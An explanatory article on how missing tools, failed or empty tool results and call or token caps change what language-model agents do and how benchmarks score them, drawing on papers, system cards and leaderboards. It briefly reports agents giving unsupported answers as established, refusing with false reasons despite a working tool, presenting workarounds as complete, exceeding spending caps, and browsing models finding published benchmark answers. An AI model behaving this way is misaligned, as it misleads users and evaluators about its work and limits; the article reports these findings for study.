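# How limited tools and missing tool results change what language-model agents do and how they score

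## What are tool limits and missing results in an agent test?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it answers or something stops it. Most of its actions are calls to tools, which are functions such as a web search, a page reader or a database lookup. To test an agent, researchers give it a task and a tool set (the functions it may call in that test), let it run, and score its answer or the final state of the environment it acted in.

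Many tests assume that every tool is stable and every reply is truthful, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the "happy path" assumption in *When Tools Fail*. In ordinary use, services time out, permissions lapse, databases have gaps, and operators cap calls because calls cost money. A score earned under those conditions depends on the model, the tools and the limits, so a low score could come from any of them.

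### The agent loop

The loop in its present form goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a paper on prompting a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions. A written thought changes nothing outside the model and brings no new information back. Only an action does that, and the model cannot carry out the action itself, because all it produces is text. The harness does it. This is the software around the model that offers the tools, runs the calls, enforces the limits and records the run. A run goes like this:

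1. The harness sends the model the task and a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model writes a call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it.
3. The harness runs the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model reads it and either writes another call, which leads back to step 3, or writes an answer, which ends the run.

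Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes much the same sequence. According to the guide, the model receives the description and results of a developer's own tool but never its code. This matters for missing results because the agent cannot inspect how the tool produced them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives the example of a lookup that returns only the first match, so the agent sees one record whether one record fits or two. If the lookup's description reads like that of a tool that lists every match, the agent cannot tell which of the two tools it is using.

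*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that when a tool breaks, the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation, and the model then retries, changes the call, tries something else or answers.

Some failures may never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which outside programs offer tools to language models, has two kinds of error. According to the protocol's *Errors*, a page for developers, a tool error is an ordinary result with an error flag, which the model reads, while a protocol error goes only to the host program. The specification, in the protocol's *Tools* (2026), is less strict and lets the host pass protocol errors to the model. The same model with the same broken tool may therefore receive the error in one harness but not in another.

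### Three ways to restrict an agent

The simplest restriction is leaving a tool out of the tool set. The agent then has to infer from the task and the remaining tools that something it needs is missing. It gets no error unless it calls the tool anyway and receives an "unknown tool" message. Tools can be missing outside tests too. Under the Model Context Protocol, the list of available tools may be empty, change over time, or depend on the caller's permissions, so two users of the same agent can have different tool sets without knowing it.

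A cap leaves every tool available but limits how much the agent may use them. The tool-call budget is the maximum number of calls an agent may make in one task, in total or per tool. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the per-tool version for *K* tools as a list of numbers (*b*₁, …, *b*ₖ). On every question, the number of calls *cᵢ* that the agent makes to tool *i* must satisfy *cᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ*. The agent's actual use, called the cost, can be far below the budget. In the paper's main set-up, the run stops as soon as any one tool's budget is used up, even if calls to the other tools remain.

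Liu and colleagues cap tool calls rather than tokens (the word fragments models read and write) because calls more directly bound how much outside information an agent can reach, and because nobody can predict how many tokens a task of many steps will need. Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), can limit time, messages, turns, tokens and money, as UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes. These limits are not interchangeable. A turn in Inspect is one model output, which can contain several tool calls, so a limit of five turns may allow a dozen calls.

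In the remaining restriction, the agent has the tool and enough budget to call it, but the call returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as valid for a question if it contains valid and usable data for that question. This definition seems right, because a company record with a founding date but no closing date is useful for finding out when the company opened but not when it closed.

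These restrictions compound. If a harness counts failed calls toward the call limit, an agent allowed five calls that tries an unavailable service three times has two left. If the test also removes the second-best tool, the agent has no other tool to switch to. Any of these restrictions can produce a blocked task, which the agent cannot properly complete with the tools and results available in that test.

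### Kinds of missing result

Problems with tool results differ in how they appear and how long they last. An explicit failure is a visible error, such as a timeout, a refused permission or "tool unavailable". A silent failure is a call that appears to succeed but returns wrong or incomplete content. A not-found result comes from a call that works but returns no record, which may mean that none exists or only that this lookup missed it. Repeating a call can clear a transient failure but not a permanent one. Zhu and colleagues combine similar distinctions, explicit or implicit and transient or permanent, and give a recovery for each case: retry after a transient failure, try another route after a permanent one, and end the task cleanly if no other route exists. With the not-found result added, the sensible next actions are roughly as follows.

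| What comes back | If the cause is transient | If the cause is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit failure**: a visible error | Repeat the same call, provided that repeating it is safe | Correct the call if the error names a mistake; otherwise switch tools, or report the failure and stop |
| **Silent failure**: apparent success, bad content | Check the content against the question, then repeat the call | Take the value from another source, or report that this one is unreliable |
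| **Not-found result**: a working call, no record | Repeat once if the service looks doubtful or the record may be new | Check the spelling and the coverage, try elsewhere, then report where the search found nothing |

The agent's fallback is what it does next. It can retry, change the call, switch tools, ask, answer from memory or stop, and the table doesn't cover all of these options.

The agent cannot see which cell it is in, though it can sometimes tell from the error text. Web services use the code 503 for "unavailable" and 403 for "forbidden", and Woo and colleagues use the two to show why one policy cannot fit all errors. A retry may clear a 503, but it will not help where a 403 means that an access token is missing. They also describe two other kinds of error. The agent can fix some errors because the message names the bad value, while others, such as a missing file, have no single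 correct response. Their warning about retries applies mainly to tools that change something, such as a payment tool, because a payment may have gone through despite a timeout. Repeating a lookup is usually harmless apart from the call it uses up.

In a silent failure, the tool's reply looks normal even though something has gone wrong. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a people-search service that uses the term "vp" for a senior post. A query for "vice_president" returned a success code and zero records, as if no such people existed. A query with a company-size range in the wrong format also returned a success code, but the service dropped the filter and returned everybody. The second reply is probably more dangerous, since an empty list at least gives some reason to suspect a problem. Incomplete lists are a milder form of silent failure. Many tools return a first page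 or a capped result without stating what they left out, according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026). *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) attributes silent failures to the whole chain of agent, connecting code, service interface and underlying tool, because any link can lose the information.

Researchers disagree on how to classify an empty reply. The grading instructions in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) count "no results" and "record not found" as signs of a working tool, because the tool ran the query and reported the outcome. Sethi and colleagues list the empty result among failures that carry no signal. The sample code in Model Context Protocol's developer pages sets the error flag when a note is missing, which makes it an explicit failure. The same event can therefore be recorded as a working tool, a failure without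 a signal, or an explicit failure, depending on who built the tool and who wrote the test. Putting not-found results in a separate class at least keeps them visible.

### One empty reply, four readings

Suppose an agent has to find the date a firm called Tarnbrook Joinery Ltd dissolved. It has a web search and a company registry, and can make five calls in total. It uses the first call on the registry, which returns "no record found". That reply has at least four possible explanations.

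- **No such record exists.** The registry covers every firm of this kind, the name is right, and the firm is not in it. The question may rest on a mistake.
- **The name is misspelled.** The firm registered as "Tarnbrooke". The record is there, and a corrected query would find it.
- **The registry does not cover the firm.** It may belong to another country, or go back only to a certain year, or drop companies once they close. In the last case the empty reply is even weak evidence that the firm did dissolve, though it gives no date.
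- **The service is faulty.** The database behind the registry timed out, and the connecting code turned the error into an empty list.

Each of the four readings requires a different next step, and the agent has four calls left. A web search is a reasonable second call, since it may find both the correct spelling and the country. The agent can use a third call to search the registry for the corrected name. If that also returns nothing, it could look up a firm it knows is registered. If that search is empty too, a fault in the service is the more likely explanation. The agent then has one call left. It could rule out more readings with a larger budget, but none with a budget of one call.

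A web search rarely comes back empty. A registry can return "no record found", but a search tool returns whatever ranks nearest to the query. Ten pages about other joiners still count as a missing result for this question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) makes the point that a search tool cannot detect its own failure.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a method for specifying how business agents should behave. It marks each piece of required evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. An empty match may not be turned into a default such as zero or "no" just because the field is blank. People who know the source must decide beforehand, based on what it covers, whether an empty match counts as a verified negative. The rule is strict, but it seems right for the registry. An empty reply from a complete and working register would establish that Tarnbrook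 Joinery is not on it today, but not the company's date of dissolution.

### How a run can end

Say the true date is 14 March 2019. The run can then end in five ways.

- **Supported correct answer.** The agent finds the record under the corrected name and gives the date in it.
- **Unsupported correct answer.** The agent gives 14 March 2019 as established, although nothing it received or retrieved establishes it. It may have recalled the date from training, or guessed well.
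- **Wrong answer.** The agent gives another date, or reports that the firm never dissolved because the registry had no entry.
- **Abstention.** The agent reports that it could not establish the date, or asks for something it lacks, such as the registration number.
- **Stopped at the limit.** The fifth call is gone and the agent has given no final answer.

Whether an answer is supported matters most for negative answers, which are easy to get right by accident. *GroundEval* (2026) includes questions about things that did not happen, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. The agent must both answer "no" and have checked the places where such a report would be. A wrong answer can also be supported, as when the agent accurately repeats an outdated record from the registry. The fault then lies with the source, though a careful agent might have checked.

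There are several kinds of abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts an abstention as proper when a necessary tool keeps failing and the agent either reports the failure and says it cannot complete the task, or clearly labels the parts of its output that it could not verify. Working around the failure and presenting the result as complete does not count. Sethi and colleagues put refusals that give a false reason in a separate category, as when an agent with a working description of an account lookup tool tells the user that it cannot access account balances. Song also considers whether the abstention was avoidable. Ending with "I could not establish the date" is right if the task was blocked, but it is a failure if correcting one letter would have produced the record.

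The harness partly determines what happens when a run reaches the limit. It can cut the run off, or it can reject further calls and request a final answer, in which case the run ends in one of the other four ways. Inspect cuts the run off and scores whatever output exists at that moment. UK AISI says this output is "nearly always" scored as incorrect.

### Why one success rate merges these endings

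Most benchmarks report the share of tasks with a correct result. Write *S* for the number of supported correct answers, *U* for unsupported correct answers, *W* for wrong answers, *A* for abstentions and *L* for runs stopped at the limit. On tasks like the registry question, where the benchmark has a date to compare with and looks at nothing else, the success rate is

(*S* + *U*) / (*S* + *U* + *W* + *A* + *L*).

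The numerator includes both well-founded and lucky answers, and the other three endings all earn zero. Two invented agents with 100 runs each show how much the mix of endings can vary without changing the score.

| Ending | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported correct answer | 58 | 35 |
| Unsupported correct answer | 2 | 25 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 35 |
| Abstention | 30 | 3 |
| Stopped at the limit | 5 | 2 |
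| **Success rate** | **60%** | **60%** |

Agent 1 gives 65 answers, of which 5 (about 8%) are wrong. Agent 2 gives 95, of which 35 (about 37%) are wrong. This difference matters to anyone who has to act on the answers, but the success rate doesn't show it.

Comparisons between conditions have the same problem. If removing the registry from the tool set lowers an agent's success rate by twenty points, the lost successes may have become abstentions, which take up some of the user's time, or confident wrong dates, which could do much more harm. The rate may also stay the same because the agent now recalls dates that it used to look up. That could easily happen on questions about well-known firms, and the unchanged score would not show that the answers had lost all their support.

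Scoring rules can give two endings different points only if the test recorded the difference between them. The final answer alone is not enough, since "14 March 2019" reads the same whether the agent found the date or guessed it. To tell the two apart, a grader needs what Anthropic calls the transcript, the complete record of a run with its tool calls and their results.

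## How much does a score change when tools are removed?

Running one model on the same questions with and without a tool is the direct way to measure what the tool contributes. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o3 correctly answered 49% of SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 95.4% for o3 with web browsing and states that the earlier o3 figures came from runs without it. On PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people, o3 scored 59% without browsing and 96.6% with it.

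The 46-point gap on SimpleQA is a little uncertain because the two figures come from separate rounds of testing. When OpenAI retested o3 without web access for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model scored 54%, which would make the gap 41 points.

Most of the lost correct answers became wrong answers. Without browsing, o3 was right on 49% of SimpleQA questions and wrong on 51%, so it almost never declined to answer. But in the GPT-5 card's test without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini left about half of the questions unanswered. It was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, while o4-mini had similar accuracy, 24%, but was wrong on 75%.

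OpenAI also tested longer answers, with browsing on and off. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and other copies used a browser to check them. The table gives the share of wrong claims, taken from the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Subject of the answer | o3, browsing on | o3, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, on | gpt-5-thinking, off |
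|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (LongFact) | 4.5% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| People, places and other objects (LongFact) | 5.1% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 5.7% | 24.2% | 1.0% | 3.7% |

Turning browsing off raised o3's error rate by about a third on questions about concepts and more than fourfold on biographies. This is probably because training text often covers general concepts but rarely mentions a particular person's dates and positions. The average effect of browsing for o3 would therefore depend heavily on the mix of questions.

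### Smaller gaps on expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and developers often report scores both with and without tools. Vellum, an AI software vendor, reprints Anthropic's figures for three Claude models from 2026. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives DeepSeek's figures for its own model, and *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about the benchmark, gives figures for Claude Mythos Preview. The last column divides the gain from tools by the no-tool failure rate, because the gain cannot be larger than that rate.

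| Model and test | No tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Gain as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, SimpleQA | 49.0% | 95.4% | 46.4 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, same | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, same | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5, same | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

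Tools also change the gap between models' scores. DeepSeek's model is 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 without tools and 5 points behind with them. The comparison is rough, since each developer ran its own test and DeepSeek did not list its tools.

"With tools" can also include several features at once. Claude Mythos Preview had web search, page fetching and code execution, plus a feature that condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens so that a run could continue up to 3 million tokens. The 7.9 points are the combined effect of all four, so they can't be attributed to web search alone.

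Some of the gain from tools may also come from finding published answers, which OpenAI warns may let a browsing model score well without solving the problems. When testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had retrieved it from such a site. Without such precautions, a score with tools partly measures how easy the answers are to find online.

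### What the difference measures

On SimpleQA, the tool mostly supplies information that the model lacks, whereas a calculator does computation that the model does badly. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked models to square numbers of 4 to 40 digits. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 11% without a calculator and 100% with one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 81% to 100%. On easier multiplication problems, GPT-5.5 scored 99% without the calculator, so the tool could add only one point.

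A tool can also lead a model to check an answer it would otherwise have given from memory. This effect is harder to measure, because correcting a mistake and finding a new fact raise the score equally. An evaluator could ask the model to answer before searching, then count how often the search changes its answer. None of the comparisons above included this step, so they can't show how much of o3's gain came from checking.

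### Leaving the decision to the model

A model with access to a tool may not use it, or may use it on the wrong questions. Wu and colleagues separate these problems by testing six open models and GPT-5.5 on every question under several conditions. In the no-tool condition, the model answers alone. In the "always tool" condition, the harness forces a call and the model answers from the result. In the self-decision condition, the model reads a description of the tool and chooses whether to call it.

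The fourth condition, "optimal", is a calculation from the first two. Let *s*₀(*x*) be the score on question *x* without the tool and *s*₁(*x*) the score with it, both between 0 and 1. The gain from calling is

Δ(*x*) = *s*₁(*x*) − *s*₀(*x*),

and the optimal policy calls the tool only where Δ(*x*) is above zero. Its score is the average, over all questions, of whichever of the two scores is higher.

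In the main search task, the agent writes a paragraph on each of 500 names and terms from real chat logs, and a language model grades the facts in each paragraph. The table gives the scores and, in brackets, the share of questions on which the agent called the tool.

| Model | No tool | Always tool | Self-decision | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
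| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral and GPT-5.5 each score the same when they can choose whether to search as when they have no search tool, but for different reasons. Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have added 13 points. GPT-5.5 searched on a third of the questions and gained nothing overall. Someone who compared only these two scores would conclude that search is useless to both models, which is badly wrong for Mistral.

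Searching can also lower scores. GPT-OSS-120B scored low or middling without search on 350 of the 500 questions, and a forced search raised its score on 44% of those. On the 150 questions where it had already scored high, a forced search lowered its score on 32%. For one of these, "Sky Blue", the model described the colour without search and got full marks. The search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and the model wrote about football and scored 0.58.

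Forcing models to call the calculator lowered scores more often on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. Six of the seven models did worse, and Mistral fell from 0.52 to 0.28. The calculator only does the arithmetic, so the model still has to turn the story into a correct expression and use the result properly. Forced search also lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.65 to 0.57 on short factual questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, but it raised the scores of the six open models by 25 to 48 points.

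The optimal scores are probably out of reach. Achieving them would require seeing both results before choosing, and taking the better of two runs rewards luck as well as good judgement. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which Wu and colleagues had to run at a setting that makes its answers vary. The set-up is also narrower than a full agent loop because the model decides once and gets at most five search results, each with a title, a snippet and an address. An agent that can open pages and search again may gain more.

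The models' answers about whether they needed help were also unreliable. The answers changed with the wording of the question, and GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool after answering that it did not need one.

### Choosing calls under a cap

If a budget allows only *K* calls across all the questions, it is best to use them on the *K* questions with the largest positive Δ(*x*). Wu and colleagues gave the models an imaginary $10,000 and varied the price of a call so that the money could pay for calls on between 1% and 100% of the questions. Before each question, the prompt included the price, the number of questions already answered and the number of calls made so far. One version also included the number of calls left.

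Wu and colleagues scored the models' choices by comparing the first *K* questions on which a model called the tool with the *K* most valuable questions. They used normalised discounted cumulative gain, a standard ranking measure that equals 1 when the two sets match. Agreement was weak. GPT-OSS, Llama and Mistral sometimes picked the single most valuable question when they had very few calls, but agreement fell sharply as the number of allowed calls grew.

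This comparison puts the models at some disadvantage. They received the questions one at a time, with no information about whether a later question would be a better use of a call, whereas the ideal allocation is based on all 500 results. Even a model that judged every question perfectly would miss some of the best *K*. The weak agreement therefore reflects both poor judgement and the lack of information about later questions, and the test does not separate the two.

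When the prompt stated how many calls were left, most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still exceeded the spending cap. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even at prices above $50, which allowed fewer than 200 calls. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none of them controlled their spending. The cap existed only in the prompt and the harness still ran the extra calls, so an operator who needs a firm limit should enforce it in the harness.

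Wu and colleagues allocated tool calls better with a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether it needs help. When models could call the tool on at most 40% of the entity questions, the classifier raised Qwen3-30B-IT's score from 0.74 to 0.78 and Gemma's from 0.67 to 0.71. But it is easier to predict that a model will fail alone than that the tool will help. On GSM-Hard, the classifier lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43 because it directed more calls to a calculator that Mistral uses badly.

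### Can fewer tools raise success?

The comparisons so far remove a tool that might help, but a large tool set also contains many tools that are irrelevant to the task. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shorter list makes it easier for the model to choose a tool. They pooled 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard, ranked them by how well their descriptions matched each request, and showed only the top of the ranking to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to pick exactly one. For the adaptive lists, a small program decided where to cut the ranking for each request.

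| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Right tool picked, if listed | Right tool picked, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Shorter lists made the choice more accurate but left out the right tool more often. The five-tool list scored slightly higher overall, but the difference between 71.7% and 73.3% is only two of the 120 requests, so shortening the list seems to have made no overall difference.

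Even the gain in choice accuracy is smaller than it looks, because the short lists contain the right tool mainly on requests where the ranking placed it near the top, and those requests are probably easier. On the 78 requests where the right tool ranked first, every list included it, and the model picked correctly 96.2% of the time from the adaptive lists and 94.9% of the time from the five-tool lists, a difference of about one request.

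On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, removing distracting tools helped the model choose, but removing the needed tool lowered the success rate more. The five-tool lists always included the right tool, yet the model picked it only 60.9% of the time, so distracting tools can mislead it. The adaptive lists included the right tool on 62.3% of these requests, and the model then picked it 76.8% of the time, for a success rate of about 48%. Over all 120 requests, a perfect filter that dropped only distractors from the five-tool lists could add at most 11 points (from 73.3% to 84.2%).

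Extra tools seem to matter more when they closely resemble the right one. *ToolDreamer* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 between 10 and 128 tools, with the extra ones picked at random, and performance barely changed until the models hit a technical limit, which for Qwen3 was the amount of text it could take in. Random extras are rarely plausible choices. The pool of Repantis and colleagues, however, contains calculate_triangle_area, calc_area_triangle and calculate_area, and ranking tools by description brings such lookalikes to the top together. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that wrong choices are especially common among tools with similar names. It also describes a case where the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, so trimming a list can save money even where it doesn't improve the choice.

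Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, define the difference between needed and surplus tools formally. Each task *x* has a smallest set of required tools *Gₓ*, and a tool set *A* is sufficient only if it contains all of *Gₓ*. The payoff is

*U*(*A*, *x*) = 1[*Gₓ* ⊆ *A*] − *λ* Σ *cⱼ*,

where the first term is 1 if the set is sufficient and 0 if not, *cⱼ* is the cost of each tool *j* in *A*, and *λ* sets how much costs count. Removing a surplus tool saves its cost, while removing a required one loses the whole value of the task. In a live test on retail customer-service tasks, their method cut the number of lookup tools shown from 7 to 4.4 on average, with comparable success. That fits the formula, in which surplus tools cost something but do not cause failures.

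The formula leaves out confusion between similar tools. It also assumes that each task has only one smallest set of tools, when many have several. In the Tarnbrook example, the dissolution date might be both in the company registry and on a web page. Removing only the registry or only web search might then leave the score unchanged, so a researcher who tested one removal at a time would conclude that neither tool matters, even though removing both would make the task impossible.

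## How do limits on calls and tokens change success?

An agent with every tool it needs can still fail if it runs out of calls or tokens before finishing. The effect of a cap depends mainly on how many runs reach it. In the experiments below, a tighter cap barely lowered one agent's success rate but cut another's by 26 percentage points.

### The budget problem

Liu and colleagues turn their per-tool budget into an optimisation problem. Let *x* be a question, *y*(*x*) its correct answer and *π* the agent's policy, which means its whole way of choosing actions. Under that policy the agent answers *ŷ*(*x*) and makes *cᵢ*(*x*; *π*) calls to tool *i*. With a budget of *bᵢ* calls for each tool, the goal is to

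maximise Acc(*π*) = E[ 1{*ŷ*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)} ]

subject to *cᵢ*(*x*; *π*) ≤ *bᵢ* for every tool *i* and every question *x*.

The term 1{…} is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E is the expected share of correct answers. The cap applies to each question separately, so an agent cannot save calls on an easy question and use them on a hard one. The models in Wu and colleagues' test with an imaginary $10,000 could do this.

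To measure the cost, as opposed to the budget, Liu and colleagues put calls and tokens on one scale by pricing both:

*C*(*x*; *π*) = *c*ₜₒₖₑₙ(*x*; *π*) + Σ *cᵢ*(*x*; *π*) · *Pᵢ*,

where *c*ₜₒₖₑₙ is the bill for tokens and *Pᵢ* is the price of one call to tool *i*. They charge a tenth of a cent for each search query or page, and the model provider's own rates for tokens. Their harness counts individual queries and pages, so a single message with five queries in it uses five units of the search budget.

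### Raising the cap on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. Liu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a search tool and a page reader, each with its own cap. The table shows averages per question. The agent in the last row could see how much of its budget was left.

| Agent | Cap per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages read | Cost |
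|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| Ordinary | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| Ordinary | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| Sees its remaining budget | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the cap tenfold less than doubled the number of searches. The ordinary agent reached the search limit on 9.2% of questions with a cap of 30, on 0.8% with a cap of 50, and on none with a cap of 100. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent usually stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, without registering that it had calls left.

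An agent that isn't told its cap behaves the same way until it reaches that cap, so a higher cap can only change the runs that were cut short. Apart from random variation, raising the cap from 50 to 100 could therefore add at most 0.8 points.

Random variation matters here because the gaps in the table are small. Liu and colleagues report an average of 12.6% ± 1.2 over three runs at the cap of 100. If 1.2 is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the figure for two three-run averages is about 1.0. The differences of 2.3 points between caps of 10 and 100, and 2.5 points from showing the budget at a cap of 10, are roughly 1.4 to 2.6 times those standard deviations. Both effects are probably real, but their size is uncertain. The 0.2-point difference between the last two rows is too small to be meaningful,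 so the informed agent appears to have matched the ordinary one with about 40% fewer searches and at 31% lower cost.

Some of the rise from 10.5% to 12.6% is probably noise too. Only 9.2% of questions had reached the cap of 30. To gain 2.1 points from them, the agent would have had to answer nearly a quarter of them correctly, about twice its overall rate, after 30 searches on each had failed. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better test because it reached the cap of 30 on 43% of questions. Increasing its cap to 100 raised its accuracy only from 9.0% to 10.0%, so more searching helped neither model much on these questions.

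### Showing the agent what is left

The last row of the table comes from the Budget Tracker, an addition to the prompt that needs no training. It works as follows.

1. At the start, the prompt explains that search and page reading have separate budgets and gives advice for four levels. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 30% and 70%, it should send two or three precise ones, and between 10% and 30%, a single focused one. Below 10%, it should make a call only if it has to.
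2. After each tool result, the harness adds a short block with the units used and the units remaining for each tool.
3. The model reads the block before it chooses its next action.
4. If the agent is still unsure and has no calls left, the prompt asks for the answer "None", which is an abstention.

The measured gain is the joint effect of the count and the advice. Part of it may come from using more of the allowed calls, since at a cap of 10 the agent with the tracker made about 9.6 calls per question and the agent without it made 8.5. With a cap of 100, Liu and colleagues tried three models on three sets of search questions, and the tracker raised the average score in all nine cases, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. If the tracker had no effect, the chance of all nine scores rising would be 1 in 512.

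The effect is far larger where the cap stops many runs. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview a single cap on all its calls in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that an agent must fix by running commands. The last column shows the cost per success, which is the average token bill divided by the success rate. The security company Irregular proposes this measure in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

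| Agent | Cap | Bugs fixed | Average calls | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 50¢ |
| Ordinary | 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | 38¢ |
| Ordinary | 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 34¢ |
| With tracker | 50 | 55.4% | 45.7 | 34¢ |
| With tracker | 70 | 70.0% | 55.1 | 33¢ |

The ordinary agent used an average of 46 of its 50 calls, which means many runs must have ended before the repair was complete. Twenty more calls added 26 points. At a cap of 50, the tracker added 18.6 points with almost the same number of calls, and that gain is far larger than chance would produce on 500 tasks.

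As the cap rises, cost per success falls on SWE-bench, because a few more calls turn nearly finished work into successes. On BrowseComp it rises, from 50¢ at a cap of 10 to 79¢ at 100, because most of the extra searching doesn't lead to a success. AISI expects cost per success to fall at first as the cap rises, then rise once extra steps only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The cap with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable choice if money is the concern, but not for finding out the most that a model can do.

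### How BATS spends a budget

BATS, short for Budget Aware Test-time Scaling, is a fuller system that Liu and colleagues built on top of the tracker.

1. The agent sorts the clues in the question. Broad clues, such as a profession, help it find candidates. Narrow ones help it check them later.
2. It writes a plan as a branching checklist, marks each step as pending, done, failed or partial, and notes how many calls the step used. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
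3. Before each action, the agent sees its remaining budget. It then calls a tool or proposes an answer.
4. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks every clue and marks it satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. The checker then picks one of three outcomes. "Success" stores the answer and starts a fresh attempt with whatever budget is left. "Continue" keeps to the same line of search, and "pivot" abandons it. A pivot is also the choice when too little budget remains to finish the current plan.
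6. A summary of what the agent learned and why it failed replaces the old record, which saves tokens.
7. When any tool's budget runs out, a model picks the best of the stored answers. If there are none, the system returns the last answer the agent proposed, although it never passed the check.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. The ordinary agent had the same limit but used far less of it. BATS averaged 87 searches and 14 pages per question and cost about $1.10 per question, roughly eleven times as much as the ordinary agent. When BATS stopped at the first answer that passed its check, it scored 18.7%, so nearly half of its gain came from starting again after it already had an answer.

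A fairer comparison for BATS is running the ordinary agent many times and taking the most common answer. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, BATS scored 37% at about $0.23 per question, while voting cost more than $0.50 per question for a similar score. Some of the gain therefore comes from better planning and checking rather than extra spending.

All of these BrowseComp scores are now out of date. In October 2026, Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2% and the newer GPT-6 Astra second. Its notes give single-agent scores of 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for Sol, and LLM Reference lists Sol's 90.4% separately from the score of a multi-agent version. The distinction matters for budgets because several agents together can use several times as many calls and tokens as one. Steel.dev lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% with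 multiple agents.

Current models can also do well with modest caps. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, tested four of them in August 2026 with limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns did best, at 89.0% (95% range 86.2% to 91.3%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 100 searches, had answered about one question in eight.

### Do agents keep to a budget?

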